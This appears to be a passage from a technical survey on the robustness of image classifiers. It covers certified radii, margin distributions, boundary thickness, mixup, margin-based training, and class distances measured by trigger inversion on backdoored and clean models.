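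Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier, built from the original one. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and outputs the label that most copies receive. If the boundary were flat and at distance *d* from the image, the share of copies on the correct side would be p = Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Hence d = σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the flat boundary is the worst case, so the majority label cannot change within

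R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

in L2, whatever the shape of the boundary. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.326 = 0.58. In practice, one must estimate p from a finite number of copies. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, we can only be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 0.95 for this σ.

The true margin is somewhere between the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful attack found, and the two can be far apart. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares certified accuracy with accuracy under attack for networks that label every pixel of a pet photograph, using the worst result from three attacks on each image. The gap between the two accuracies widened as the limit on perturbation size grew. Some of this gap comes from certificates that underestimate the margin, and some from attacks that miss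 small successful perturbations.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a similar gap for the image classifier HyCAS. When only small changes to the image were allowed, its accuracy under L-infinity attack was well above its certified L2 accuracy. This is evidence of a real gap even though the norms differ, because an L-infinity limit allows every change that an L2 limit of the same size allows, and many more. Accuracy under L2 attack should therefore be at least as high as accuracy under L-infinity attack.

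Comparisons between different models are less informative. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists a certified CIFAR-10 accuracy of 49.0% for the 2022 network AOL at an L2 limit of 108/255. The new LipNeXt networks did better than earlier ones at almost every other limit tested. The best robust accuracy measured by attack is about 75%, at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. An L2 certificate of 108/255 covers L-infinity changes only up to 108/255 divided by √3,072, or just under 2/255, so the difference between the two accuracies is not meaningful.

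### The distribution of margins

Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of samples that the network classifies correctly with a margin above ε. Scionis and colleagues write it as

ρ(ε) = (number of samples with m(x) > ε) / (number of samples).

The curve of robust accuracy against ε starts at the clean accuracy when ε = 0 and falls each time ε passes a sample's margin, so the full curve shows the distribution of margins. Because attacks overestimate some margins, the measured curve can lie above the true one.

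Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured L2 distances for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class. They chose images that both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network classified correctly, and scaled the results by each network's clean accuracy.

| L2 radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% |
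| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.7% |

Only two of the 100 images were more than 0.25 from the ordinary network's boundary. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) reports that the sample margin helps to identify vulnerable images in adversarially trained models but not in brittle ones, where almost every image is vulnerable. The short distances in the ordinary network may explain this difference. In robust models, the output margin, which takes little computation, can sometimes serve as a proxy for the sample margin.

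The area under the curve equals the mean margin, because each sample contributes a strip as long as its margin. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives a mean of about 0.12 for the ordinary network and 0.84 for the adversarially trained one. But a model with a higher mean margin can be less accurate at a given radius. For example, if one model has a margin of 0.5 on every image and another has 0.1 on half the images and 1.0 on the rest, the second has the higher mean, 0.55. At a radius of 0.3, the first is right on every image and the second on only half. At 0.7, the first is wrong on every image and the second is still right on half. In experiments on boundary thickness, the average margin also failed to rank models by robustness.

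Real models also change rank with the radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied it, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two in the L-infinity ranking. They propose ranking each model by how far its curve lies below the best curve in the group over the whole range of radii, which removes the need to choose one radius. This still reduces each curve to one number, so a user who faces attacks of a known size is better served by the curve's value at that size.

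The dataset margin is a minimum, so a single image can bring it close to zero, as with the minimum separation. Guo and Zhang describe work by Wu and Yu that found a possible trade-off between the minimum and average margins. Raising the minimum seems to help accuracy on new data, while raising the average seems to help robustness. But training on the plain average gave poor clean accuracy, because a few extremely robust samples dominated the average.

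Summaries of sample margins don't show how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. Paiton and colleagues found the direction to the nearest boundary point, then searched for the nearest boundary point in a direction at right angles to the first, then in one at right angles to both, and so on for 50 directions. For the ordinary network, the boundary was still within 0.25 along the tenth direction for 89 of the 100 images. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly in random directions between the ones they had found. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

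The nearby boundary points belonged to several classes. Adversarial training made the mix of neighbouring labels more even for eight of the ten classes, but less even for birds and ships. A model's sample margin can therefore increase while the order of its targeted margins changes.

### Boundary volume

The r-boundary volume is the probability that a random sample lies within distance r of the decision boundary, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, use it to study when robust classifiers are learnable. An attack can cause an error only if the sample is already wrong or lies within r of the boundary, so

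robust error ≤ clean error + r-boundary volume.

A classifier has boundary profile K if its r-boundary volume is at most Kr for every r. If the data follow a standard normal distribution and the boundary is a flat plane through the centre, the volume is about 0.8r in any number of dimensions, so roughly 8% of samples lie within 0.1 of the boundary. K is larger for more complicated regions. It grows like √(log m) for an intersection of *m* half-spaces, and it can grow like d^(1/4) for general convex sets in *d* dimensions.

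An established method fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies each point by whether the polynomial is above a threshold. The result can be nearly as accurate as the best classifier with a small profile and still have a very large boundary volume itself. The obvious remedy is to limit how much the polynomial varies within distance r of each sample, but computing that variation is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues avoid the computation by giving the polynomial Q(x, a) an extra input *a* that stands for a radius, and requiring that

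‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖₂ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

Under this condition, Q rises at least as fast with the radius as it can with any movement of x, so going from (x + z, 0) to (x, r) never lowers Q if z has length at most r. Q(x, r) is therefore an upper bound on every value Q(x + z, 0) in the ball of radius r around x, and Q(x, −r) is a lower bound. Keeping the two bounds close together limits how much Q can vary within the ball, without a search over it. The algorithm satisfies the condition only approximately and uses a smoothing step to compensate.

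For normally distributed data, the algorithm produces a classifier with boundary volume of order Kr and a clean error within ε of the best possible for profile K, so accuracy and a small boundary volume do not fundamentally conflict there. When Kr is at most of order ε, the running time is d raised to a power of about K²/ε². The theorem does not offer a practical way to train image classifiers, because this exponent is around 100 for K = 1 and ε = 0.1, and because photographs are not normally distributed.

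### Small margins that random noise misses

A network can have tiny margins on nearly every image and still withstand large random noise. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a bound for a flat boundary at distance ε from a sample. If we pick a random point within distance δ of the sample in *n* dimensions, the probability that it lies across the boundary is at most

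½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) and noise up to five times the margin, this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. At ten times the margin, it is about one in ten million. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary, so a random change five times as long as the margin typically covers less than a tenth of the distance to the boundary.

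Sutton and colleagues then tested real networks. They trained one network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10 and attacked the images. The attack typically succeeded on about 90% of the test images, and they tried 2,000 random changes on each of these. When the changes were up to twice the size of the successful attack, at least one of the 2,000 caused an error on only 0.17% of these images. The share was 2.6% at five times the size and 41% at ten times. For a standard ImageNet network, it was 2.5% at ten times.

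These rates are low, but far higher than the flat-boundary formula predicts. By that formula, 2,000 tries at ten times the margin should succeed on at most about 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, but they succeeded on 41%. One likely reason is that the true margins were smaller than those the attack found. Another is that a real boundary is close in many directions at once, as Paiton and colleagues measured. The formula explains why random testing misses small margins, but it is not a reliable way to predict how often this happens.

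Randomised smoothing also relies on random noise, and Sutton and colleagues criticise such methods as inefficient in high dimensions. Smoothing works because its noise is much longer than the radius it certifies. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has an L2 length of about 14, compared with the radius of 0.58 in the example above. However, the network must stay accurate on very noisy images. When Sutton and colleagues added large random noise during ordinary training, accuracy dropped sharply and the networks were almost as easy to attack as before.

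### Training for larger margins

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) turned the first-order estimate into a training loss. For each wrong class *j*, the penalty is

max{ 0, γ + (fⱼ(x) − fᵧ(x)) / ‖∇fⱼ(x) − ∇fᵧ(x)‖_q }.

The penalty for a correctly classified sample at estimated distance *d* from the boundary is γ − *d* if *d* is below the desired margin γ, and zero otherwise. For a misclassified sample, it is γ + *d*. The same formula works in hidden layers, with activations in place of pixels. To save computation, the training program treats the denominator of the distance estimate as a constant when it updates the weights.

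The results looked good by the standards of 2018. On MNIST, attack images made with another network at a limit of 0.1 cut an ordinary model's accuracy to 67%, while the best margin-trained model kept 90%. On ImageNet, the margin loss raised accuracy against a single-gradient-step attack of size 0.1 from 33% to 44%. The loss also helped without an attacker. When 80% of the MNIST training labels were replaced at random, it raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.4%.

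Brooks and colleagues tested the loss again with stronger attacks, this time applying the loss only to the input layer and only to the highest-scoring wrong class. They also tried parts of DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training), a later method that Xu, Sun and colleagues published in 2023. For each model, the table shows the version with the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under APGD, an improved form of PGD, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Burn-in is a period of ordinary training before the margin loss begins.

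| Training | Clean | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Large-margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, weight 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| The same, weight 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Large-margin loss with FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

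The model in the fifth row withstood APGD on almost half the test images, but AutoAttack found a successful change for nearly all of them. The margins of those images were therefore below 8/255, and training had only made the successful changes harder for APGD to find.

Rescaling may explain this. With the denominator held constant, each weight update raises the output margin at the sample, which larger scores can do without moving the boundary. Larger scores also flatten the softmax loss that APGD follows. DyART avoids this problem by finding the closest boundary point and raising the correct class's score gap there. The gap at that point is zero, so multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves it at zero, and raising it requires moving the boundary. Brooks and colleagues also suspect that DyART's advantage comes from its more accurate margin gradients.

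They further conclude that it helps to penalise small margins more heavily, as DyART's exponential penalty does. Their figures offer little support for this. At the same weight of 25, the exponential penalty did slightly worse than the original one, and the large improvement came when they raised the weight to 1,000. With their settings, the exponential penalty pushes a sample on the boundary only about 1.2 times as hard as one that has almost reached the desired margin.

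Between these two methods came Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, by Ding and colleagues (2020). As Guo and Zhang describe it, MMA estimates each margin with a variant of PGD that looks for the shortest successful change, and adds the penalty

Σ max{ 0, m_max − m̂(x) }

over the correctly classified samples, where m̂(x) is the estimated margin. Standard adversarial training uses one limit for every image. In MMA the effort depends on the image, and samples whose margin has reached m_max no longer contribute to the penalty.

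Samples near the decision boundary may not need the strongest perturbations during training. In the experiments of *Robust Alignment* (2026), weakening the perturbations on these samples left robustness almost unchanged, and a suitable strength improved clean accuracy.

Other methods raise the certified lower bound instead of an estimate of the margin. Melis and colleagues combine IBP with adversarial examples and the outputs of an adversarially trained teacher network. Copying the teacher's outputs gave up to 5.40 percentage points more certified accuracy than copying its internal features. They also note that IBP's wide intervals work better in training than tighter bounds, apparently because tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise.

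The largest recent gains in measured robustness have come from more data and computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 model by Bartoldson and colleagues that reached 74% robust accuracy after adversarial training on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Under their scaling law, robust accuracy levels off at around 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. Certified accuracy also rises with generated data, by about five points each time the training set doubles.

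## The thickness of the decision boundary

Two classifiers can have the same decision boundary and still differ in how quickly their scores change as an image crosses it. In one, a tiny change to a photograph might lower the probability of "cat" from 90% to 10%, while the other might need a large change. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed measuring the length of this transition, and argued that it indicates robustness better than the margin does. (A different Yang led the work on r-separation.)

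### The definition and its choices

Let f(x)ᵢ be the softmax probability of class *i*, and let gᵢⱼ(x) = f(x)ᵢ − f(x)ⱼ. Take two inputs, xᵣ and xₛ, to which the classifier gives the labels *i* and *j*, and join them by the line x(t) = t·xᵣ + (1 − t)·xₛ. Boundary thickness is

Θ = E [ ‖xᵣ − xₛ‖ ∫₀¹ 1{α < gᵢⱼ(x(t)) < β} dt ].

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 where the gap between the two probabilities is between α and β, and 0 elsewhere. The integral is therefore the share of the line where the gap is in this range. Multiplying by the length of the line turns the share into a distance, and E averages the distance over many pairs.

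The levels α and β can be any two values between −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues mostly used 0 and 0.75, so the band starts where the two classes tie and ends where class *i* leads by 0.75. With only two classes, a lead of 0.75 means probabilities of 87.5% and 12.5%. Starting the band at −0.75 would also include the other side of the boundary and, by symmetry, double the expected result.

Each pair consisted of an image xᵣ drawn at random from the training set and an image xₛ made from it with an L2 PGD attack aimed at a random other class. An attack tends to find the nearest boundary crossing. Two random training images with different labels would need less computation, but the line between them usually crosses the boundary at a slant, which lengthens the transition. Random pairs also hide oscillations. If the scores swing back and forth ten times between two images, the line can spend as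 much of its length inside the band as it would if the scores changed only once, although the classifier is much easier to fool.

They computed the integral by evaluating the network at 128 evenly spaced points on each line. The measured thickness cannot exceed the length of the line, so a small limit on the attack's size lowers it. They also rescaled the images, which made distances about five times as large as on the usual 0–1 scale, so their values are not directly comparable with most published margins.

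With more than two classes, the band can include points far from the boundary between *i* and *j*. If a third class has a probability of 0.98, *i* has 0.015 and *j* has 0.005, the gap between *i* and *j* is 0.01 and the point counts towards the thickness.

### Linear classifiers and support vector machines

For a linear classifier with two classes, let z = w · x + b be the gap between the logits. The probabilities are σ(z) and 1 − σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so g = 2σ(z) − 1. Solving for z shows that the gap in probability reaches a level γ when

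z = ln((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)).

The adversarial direction is parallel to w, and moving a distance *s* along it changes z by ‖w‖s. If the line spans both levels, the thickness is

Θ = [ ln((1 + β)/(1 − β)) − ln((1 + α)/(1 − α)) ] / ‖w‖.

With levels of 0 and 0.75, the first logarithm is ln(1.75/0.25) = ln 7 and the second is zero, so the thickness is about 1.95/‖w‖. Along a line at angle θ to w, the thickness is 1/cos θ times as large, so it doubles at 60 degrees.

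A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained to make its smallest sample margin as large as possible. It fixes the scale of w by requiring z = 1 and z = −1 at the support vectors, the samples closest to the boundary on each side. At these samples, the gap in probability is 0.46 and −0.46, respectively. If we use those values as the levels, the thickness is 2/‖w‖, the width of the empty strip between the classes.

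Thickness also reduces to the margin for other classifiers if α = 0, β = 1 and xₛ is the nearest point where the two classes tie. Every point before the tie has a gap above 0, and softmax keeps the gap below 1, so the thickness is the full distance from the sample to xₛ. The smallest such distance over all samples and classes is the dataset margin.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the angle of the decision boundary. If the data barely vary in some direction, the boundary can tilt along it and pass very close to the samples without reducing accuracy. They found that strong regularisation, which keeps the weights small, moves a linear classifier towards choosing the class with the nearest mean, while very weak regularisation lets it overfit by tilting.

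Yang and colleagues produced a similar effect in a small neural network. They arranged two classes of points in a chessboard of 81 squares with gaps of 0.6 between them, and added noise dimensions to bring the total to 100. The network learned the chessboard. When they also shifted each square up or down by 0.05 along a third axis, the network separated the classes along that axis instead, where a far smaller change crosses the boundary. The network switched abruptly as they increased the shift from 0.01 to 0.08.

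They also proved that a thicker boundary limits how far a linear classifier can tilt. The result covers every weight vector *v* that gives each training sample a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The measure of tilt is the cosine of the angle between *v* and the SVM solution w*, with a lower cosine meaning more tilt. Smaller weights mean a thicker boundary, and the lowest possible cosine never rises as ‖v‖ grows, because scaling up the most tilted classifier keeps its direction and still satisfies the condition. Standard SVM theory also shows that the cosine is at least ‖w*‖/‖v‖, so a classifier with twice the norm of the SVM solution is at most 60 degrees from it.

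The theorem requires every score to be at least 1. Without this requirement, dividing a tilted classifier's weights by ten makes the boundary ten times as thick and leaves the tilt unchanged.

Yang and colleagues measured tilt in adversarially trained deep networks as the angle between the gradient of the score gap and the line joining two training images, over 6,400 pairs. Networks with thicker boundaries had less tilt, which agrees with a conjecture in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) that adversarial training removes tilt along directions in which the data vary little.

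### Mixup

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. For example, an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. If a two-class network fitted every blend exactly, the gap between its two class probabilities along the line between two differently labelled images would be 2t − 1, where t is the first image's share of the blend. The gap would be between 0 and 0.75 on 37.5% of the line.

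Yang and colleagues proved that no function does better in the worst case than one that changes steadily along the line between two training images. If the range of gaps from −1 to 1 is divided into 2c bands of equal width, at least one band takes up no more than 1/(2c) of the line. A steady change gives every band exactly that share, which makes the thinnest band as thick as possible. The proof assumes a perfect fit and concerns only lines between training images, so it does not establish that mixup thickens the boundary in adversarial directions.

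Mixup alone is a poor defence against strong attacks. *mixup* (2017) introduced the method and found that an ImageNet network trained with it was 2.7 times as robust as an ordinary one to a single-step gradient attack, but neither network withstood an iterative attack. *Manifold Mixup* (2018), which blends internal representations, also found no significant gain against PGD. Its explanation is that blending covers only the directions between samples, while an attacker can use any direction. The theoretical guarantee in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) applies only to single-step attacks.

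### Thickness and robustness in experiments

Yang and colleagues first compared three ways of training several CIFAR-10 networks without adversarial examples: mixup, normal training with weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at every update) and training without weight decay. They measured thickness on 320 random images, using 20-step PGD with an L2 limit of 1.0. Mixup gave the thickest boundaries and training without weight decay the thinnest. Accuracy on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, followed the same order. The boundaries became thinner each time the training program cut the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight updates. The order was the same on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. It was also the same with random pairs of images, although these gave much larger thickness values.

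They then adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255. They used about 16 settings, each varying one of five things: the learning rate, the L2 penalty on the weights (weight decay), an L1 penalty, early stopping, or cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. They kept only settings with more than 90% clean accuracy on the training images, and ran most of them for 400 epochs, or passes through the training set, to let thickness and accuracy settle. They raised the L2 limit to 2.0 to measure thickness.

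Stronger regularisation gave thicker boundaries. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller robust generalisation gap, the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images. The pattern held with 120 epochs, with an upper level of 0.5 and with smaller attack limits.

Thickness ranked the networks by robustness, but the average margin did not. The minimum margin was close to zero for every network. Yang and colleagues estimated the margins along the attack direction, which is equivalent to measuring thickness with levels of 0 and 1. When they raised the upper level from 0.9 to 1, thickness suddenly stopped ranking the networks by robustness as the level approached 1.

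### Noisy mixup

Yang and colleagues designed noisy mixup to thicken boundaries further. With a probability of 0.5, it replaces one of the two images in a blend with random noise, which has its own label, "NONE". They compared it with ordinary mixup and, on CIFAR-10, with a control that has the noise class but never blends noise with real images. The transfer attack in the table uses perturbations of at most 8/255 made on another network, and the PGD attacks take 20 steps.

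| Dataset and training | Clean | Corrupted images | Transfer attack | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 46.3% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, control | 95.3% | 82.1% | 55.5% | 4.4% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 78.0% | 11.7% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-100, mixup | 78.3% | 51.3% | 37.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100, noisy mixup | 72.2% | 52.5% | 60.1% | 1.5% | 6.7% |

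Noisy mixup produced thicker boundaries than mixup, and the gain under the transfer attack was large. Robustness to direct attack was still low, at 11.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues under 20 steps of PGD at the same limit. On corrupted images, the control achieved 3.6 of the 5.1 points of improvement, so most of that gain came from learning to recognise noise rather than from blending it with real images.

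Twenty steps of PGD may also be too few. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) tested a network trained with a combination of mixup and adversarial training, and its accuracy fell from 45.0% under ten steps of PGD to 36.4% under a thousand. The accuracy of the paper's own method fell only from 48.5% to 46.5%.

### Thickness depends on confidence

Rescaling a classifier's scores changes the thickness of its decision boundary but not the labels it assigns or the sample margins. For example, multiplying a linear classifier's weights and bias by ten divides the thickness, 1.95/‖w‖, by ten.

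With levels of 0 and 0.75, the counted stretch starts at the boundary and ends where the lead reaches 0.75 or at the sample itself, whichever comes first. For a sample at distance *d* from a linear boundary, and an attack long enough to cross it, the thickness is therefore

min( d, ln 7 / ‖w‖ ).

The table shows the effect of rescaling a classifier whose weights have norm 4, for a sample at distance 2 from the boundary.

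| Weights and bias multiplied by | Probability of the correct class | Sample margin | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 99.97% | 2 | 0.49 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 2 | 0.049 |

Thickness depends on both the distance to the boundary and the classifier's confidence. A large value means the boundary is far along the attacked line, but a small value can come from either a nearby boundary or a very confident classifier. Setting the upper level to 1 removes the dependence on confidence, so thickness measures only the margin.

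This makes the experiments harder to interpret. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, mixup trains the network to give less extreme probabilities, and cutting the learning rate usually lets a network fit its training labels more confidently. Each could change the thickness without moving the boundary. Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021), whose *Noisy Feature Mixup* adds noise to blended images or representations, note that the regularisation that smooths decision boundaries can also reduce confidence. The sudden change near an upper level of 1 also suggests that differences in confidence explain much of the ranking, although the average margin may have failed for another reason, because it was measured on training images, which overfitted networks can also classify robustly. A fairer comparison would divide each network's logits by a constant to equalise average confidence across networks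 before measuring thickness.

Rescaling can also disrupt the attack. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) divided the logits by a constant, the temperature, during training but not during testing. A CIFAR-10 network trained at a temperature of 1 had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. One trained at 100 had 94.3%, but only 37.3% under the Carlini and Wagner attack at the same limit. The second network probably learned very large logits, which left PGD with little gradient to follow. Xuan and colleagues instead count the PGD result as a gain in robustness and argue that testing at the standard temperature leaves the attack's gradients intact. In a network with such large logits, the PGD attack used to measure thickness would often fail to reach the boundary. This effect cannot explain the correlation that Yang and colleagues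 found, because large logits make the boundary thinner while raising accuracy under PGD.

### Later tests

*Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of thickness so far. They trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 models with different architectures, training methods and settings, and compared many measures with the robust generalisation gap. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For thickness, τ was −0.02 over all the models; it would be close to −1 if thicker boundaries reliably meant smaller gaps.

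The correlation was strong among models trained with standard adversarial training, the only adversarial method in the original study, but not when models trained with two variants, TRADES and MART, were included. Kim and colleagues therefore advise care when using thickness to compare models trained in different ways.

The overall figure partly reflects the choice of target, which is the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. An ordinarily trained network can have a thin boundary but no gap, because its robust accuracy can be zero on both sets. When Kim and colleagues kept only models with a fairly low loss on attacked training images, τ between thickness and the gap was −0.50. Over all the models, τ between thickness and robust accuracy on test images was 0.32, so the model with the thicker boundary was more robust in about two-thirds of pairs. The study also averaged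 thickness only over images whose label the attack changed, leaving out the images hardest to attack.

Kim and colleagues grouped models with nearly the same average loss on attacked training images and calculated τ within each group. Thickness had almost no correlation with the gap in these groups, with an average τ of 0.06. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the input, which is easier to compute, still had an average τ of −0.35. Thickness may therefore have predicted the gap mainly because it reflected how closely and confidently each model fitted its training data.

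## The smallest trigger that moves a whole class

Margins and boundary thickness both start from single images, but a backdoor attacker needs one trigger that works on many. *Model Orthogonalization* (Tao et al., IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2022) therefore measures the separation between two classes by their class distance, the size of the smallest trigger that makes a model classify images of one as the other.

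### The definition and its direction

The distance from class *a* to class *b* is

‖a → b‖ = min over T of E [ ‖T(x) − x‖ ], with x in class a.

T is a transformation, such as stamping a patch on an image. The classifier must give T(x) the label *b* for every x in class *a*. E averages the size of the change over class *a*.

Tao and colleagues add that a fixed trigger changes every image by the same amount. With a patch, the mask is the same for every image but the change in pixel values varies, so they measure the patch by the size of its mask.

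They illustrate the definition with two clouds of points on either side of a line, the decision boundary. A star marks each cloud's centre of mass, the average position of its points, and an arrow runs from the star across the line. Moving every point in the cloud by the arrow's length and direction takes most of them across. This is only an intuition, because an arrow that barely crossed the line would leave many points behind, but it explains why the distance depends on which class is moved. If the two centres are at 0 and 10 and the boundary is at 3, the first centre has to move just over 3 to cross it and the second just over 7.

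Another reason real triggers can be asymmetric is that each direction requires evidence for a different label. A trigger of only a few pixels may make a network classify turtles as birds, while the reverse may take many more. Class distance is therefore not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, which requires the same value in both directions.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

No one can try every transformation, so the measurement relies on trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search a given model for a small trigger. Tao and colleagues used Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues developed to find injected backdoors. Neural Cleanse searches only over patches of the form x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ, where *m* is again the mask and *δ* the pattern.

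For each ordered pair of classes, the measurement goes as follows.

1. Choose 100 random images of class *a* from the validation set.
2. Start with a random mask and a random pattern, and apply them to the images.
3. Use gradient descent to change the mask and the pattern so as to lower L(M(x′), b) + λ‖m‖₁, where M is the model.
4. Continue for 1,000 epochs and keep the smallest mask that gives at least 90 of the 100 images the label *b*.
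5. Run the search three times in all, and take the smallest result as the class distance.

The first term of the loss is low when the model gives the altered images the label *b*. The second is the sum of the values in the mask, weighted by λ. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes how Neural Cleanse changes λ during the search. λ starts small so that the search first finds a pattern that works, then grows so that the pattern shrinks.

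The reported distance is the mask's L1 norm, ‖m‖₁. It doesn't depend on the pattern, so a pixel can change to any colour without affecting the distance. This favours concentrated triggers. On a CIFAR-10 image, a mask of 8/255 at all 3,072 values has a size of 96, while a mask that fully replaces ten pixels has a size of 30.

The definition requires the trigger to move every sample, but the procedure accepts 90%. This share, called the flip rate, can change the result considerably. Suppose a patch of size 50 moves 90 of the 100 images, and the other ten move only when the patch reaches 200. The procedure gives a distance of 50, while the definition gives 200. A flip rate below 100% is still sensible because it keeps one odd or mislabelled image from determining the distance for its whole class, as a single duplicate does for the minimum separation of a dataset.

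The measured distance is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance in the definition. Gradient descent may miss a smaller trigger, which makes the measured distance too large. Accepting a 90% success rate and testing only 100 images make it too small.

The measurement also takes a lot of computation. Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs, which need 270 searches at three per pair. The 43 classes of GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, need 5,418. For the larger networks in their study, Tao and colleagues measured only 100 random pairs per network.

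### Distances between the CIFAR-10 classes

The table shows the distances for a normally trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Each row is the class the images come from, and each column is the class the trigger moves them to. Each value is an average over 100 random sets of images.

| From / to | Plane | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
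| Plane | – | 45 | 35 | 41 | 46 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 41 | 50 |
| Car | 67 | – | 77 | 81 | 92 | 78 | 77 | 89 | 85 | 57 |
| Bird | 50 | 64 | – | 43 | 41 | 43 | 51 | 52 | 70 | 62 |
| Cat | 59 | 61 | 40 | – | 40 | 32 | 41 | 50 | 61 | 55 |
| Deer | 51 | 61 | 35 | 47 | – | 42 | 51 | 50 | 63 | 58 |
| Dog | 67 | 68 | 53 | 38 | 48 | – | 52 | 55 | 75 | 62 |
| Frog | 70 | 66 | 33 | 46 | 48 | 53 | – | 66 | 80 | 63 |
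| Horse | 66 | 74 | 65 | 62 | 52 | 48 | 68 | – | 82 | 65 |
| Ship | 33 | 47 | 44 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 56 | 61 | – | 49 |
| Truck | 60 | 61 | 71 | 65 | 78 | 67 | 76 | 71 | 66 | – |

The most asymmetric pair is car and ship. Turning cars into ships takes a trigger of size 85, while turning ships into cars takes one of size 47. Much of the asymmetry comes from individual classes rather than from particular pairs. Turning cars into another class takes a trigger of size 78 on average, but turning planes into another class takes only 45. Ship is the hardest class to reach, with an average trigger size of 69, and bird is the easiest, with an average of 50.

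The distances agree only partly with how similar the classes look to people. Cat to dog is the shortest distance, at 32, and the class nearest to car is truck. But frog to bird (33) is almost as short as cat to dog, and shorter than bird to frog (51) or frog to deer (48).

The average over all 90 pairs is 57.48. Tao and colleagues measured nine normally trained networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and two traffic-sign datasets, and the networks' averages ranged from 53.49 to 72.05.

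### Small triggers in clean models

On a normally trained ImageNet model, Tao and colleagues found a distance of 615 from turtle to bird and 1,058 from dog to cat. Each distance is the trigger's mask summed over the three colour channels, so these are equivalent to fully replacing 205 and 353 pixels, or 0.4% and 0.7% of the image. Each trigger moved more than 90% of the images it was meant to move.

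These natural backdoors look like meaningless specks to a person. Tao and colleagues point out that dogs resemble cats more than turtles resemble birds, yet the distance is shorter for turtles and birds. They suspect the model overfitted to low-level features of the target classes. Two pairs are not much evidence for this, but the short distance from frog to bird on CIFAR-10 is a similar case.

The triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered from three poisoned ImageNet models all had sizes between 699 and 876. They were larger than the natural trigger from turtle to bird but smaller than the one from dog to cat, which makes it hard to flag poisoned models by trigger size.

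In their later study of 56 normally trained models, Tao and colleagues instead limited the trigger's size, usually to that of a comparable injected trigger, and measured how many images it could move. Most of these triggers had to move images of every class to one label. For VGG16, a standard ImageNet network, they used only 300 images to find a patch equivalent to 22 by 22 pixels that made the model assign the target label to 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. A patch injected into another ImageNet model by poisoning covered about five times the area.

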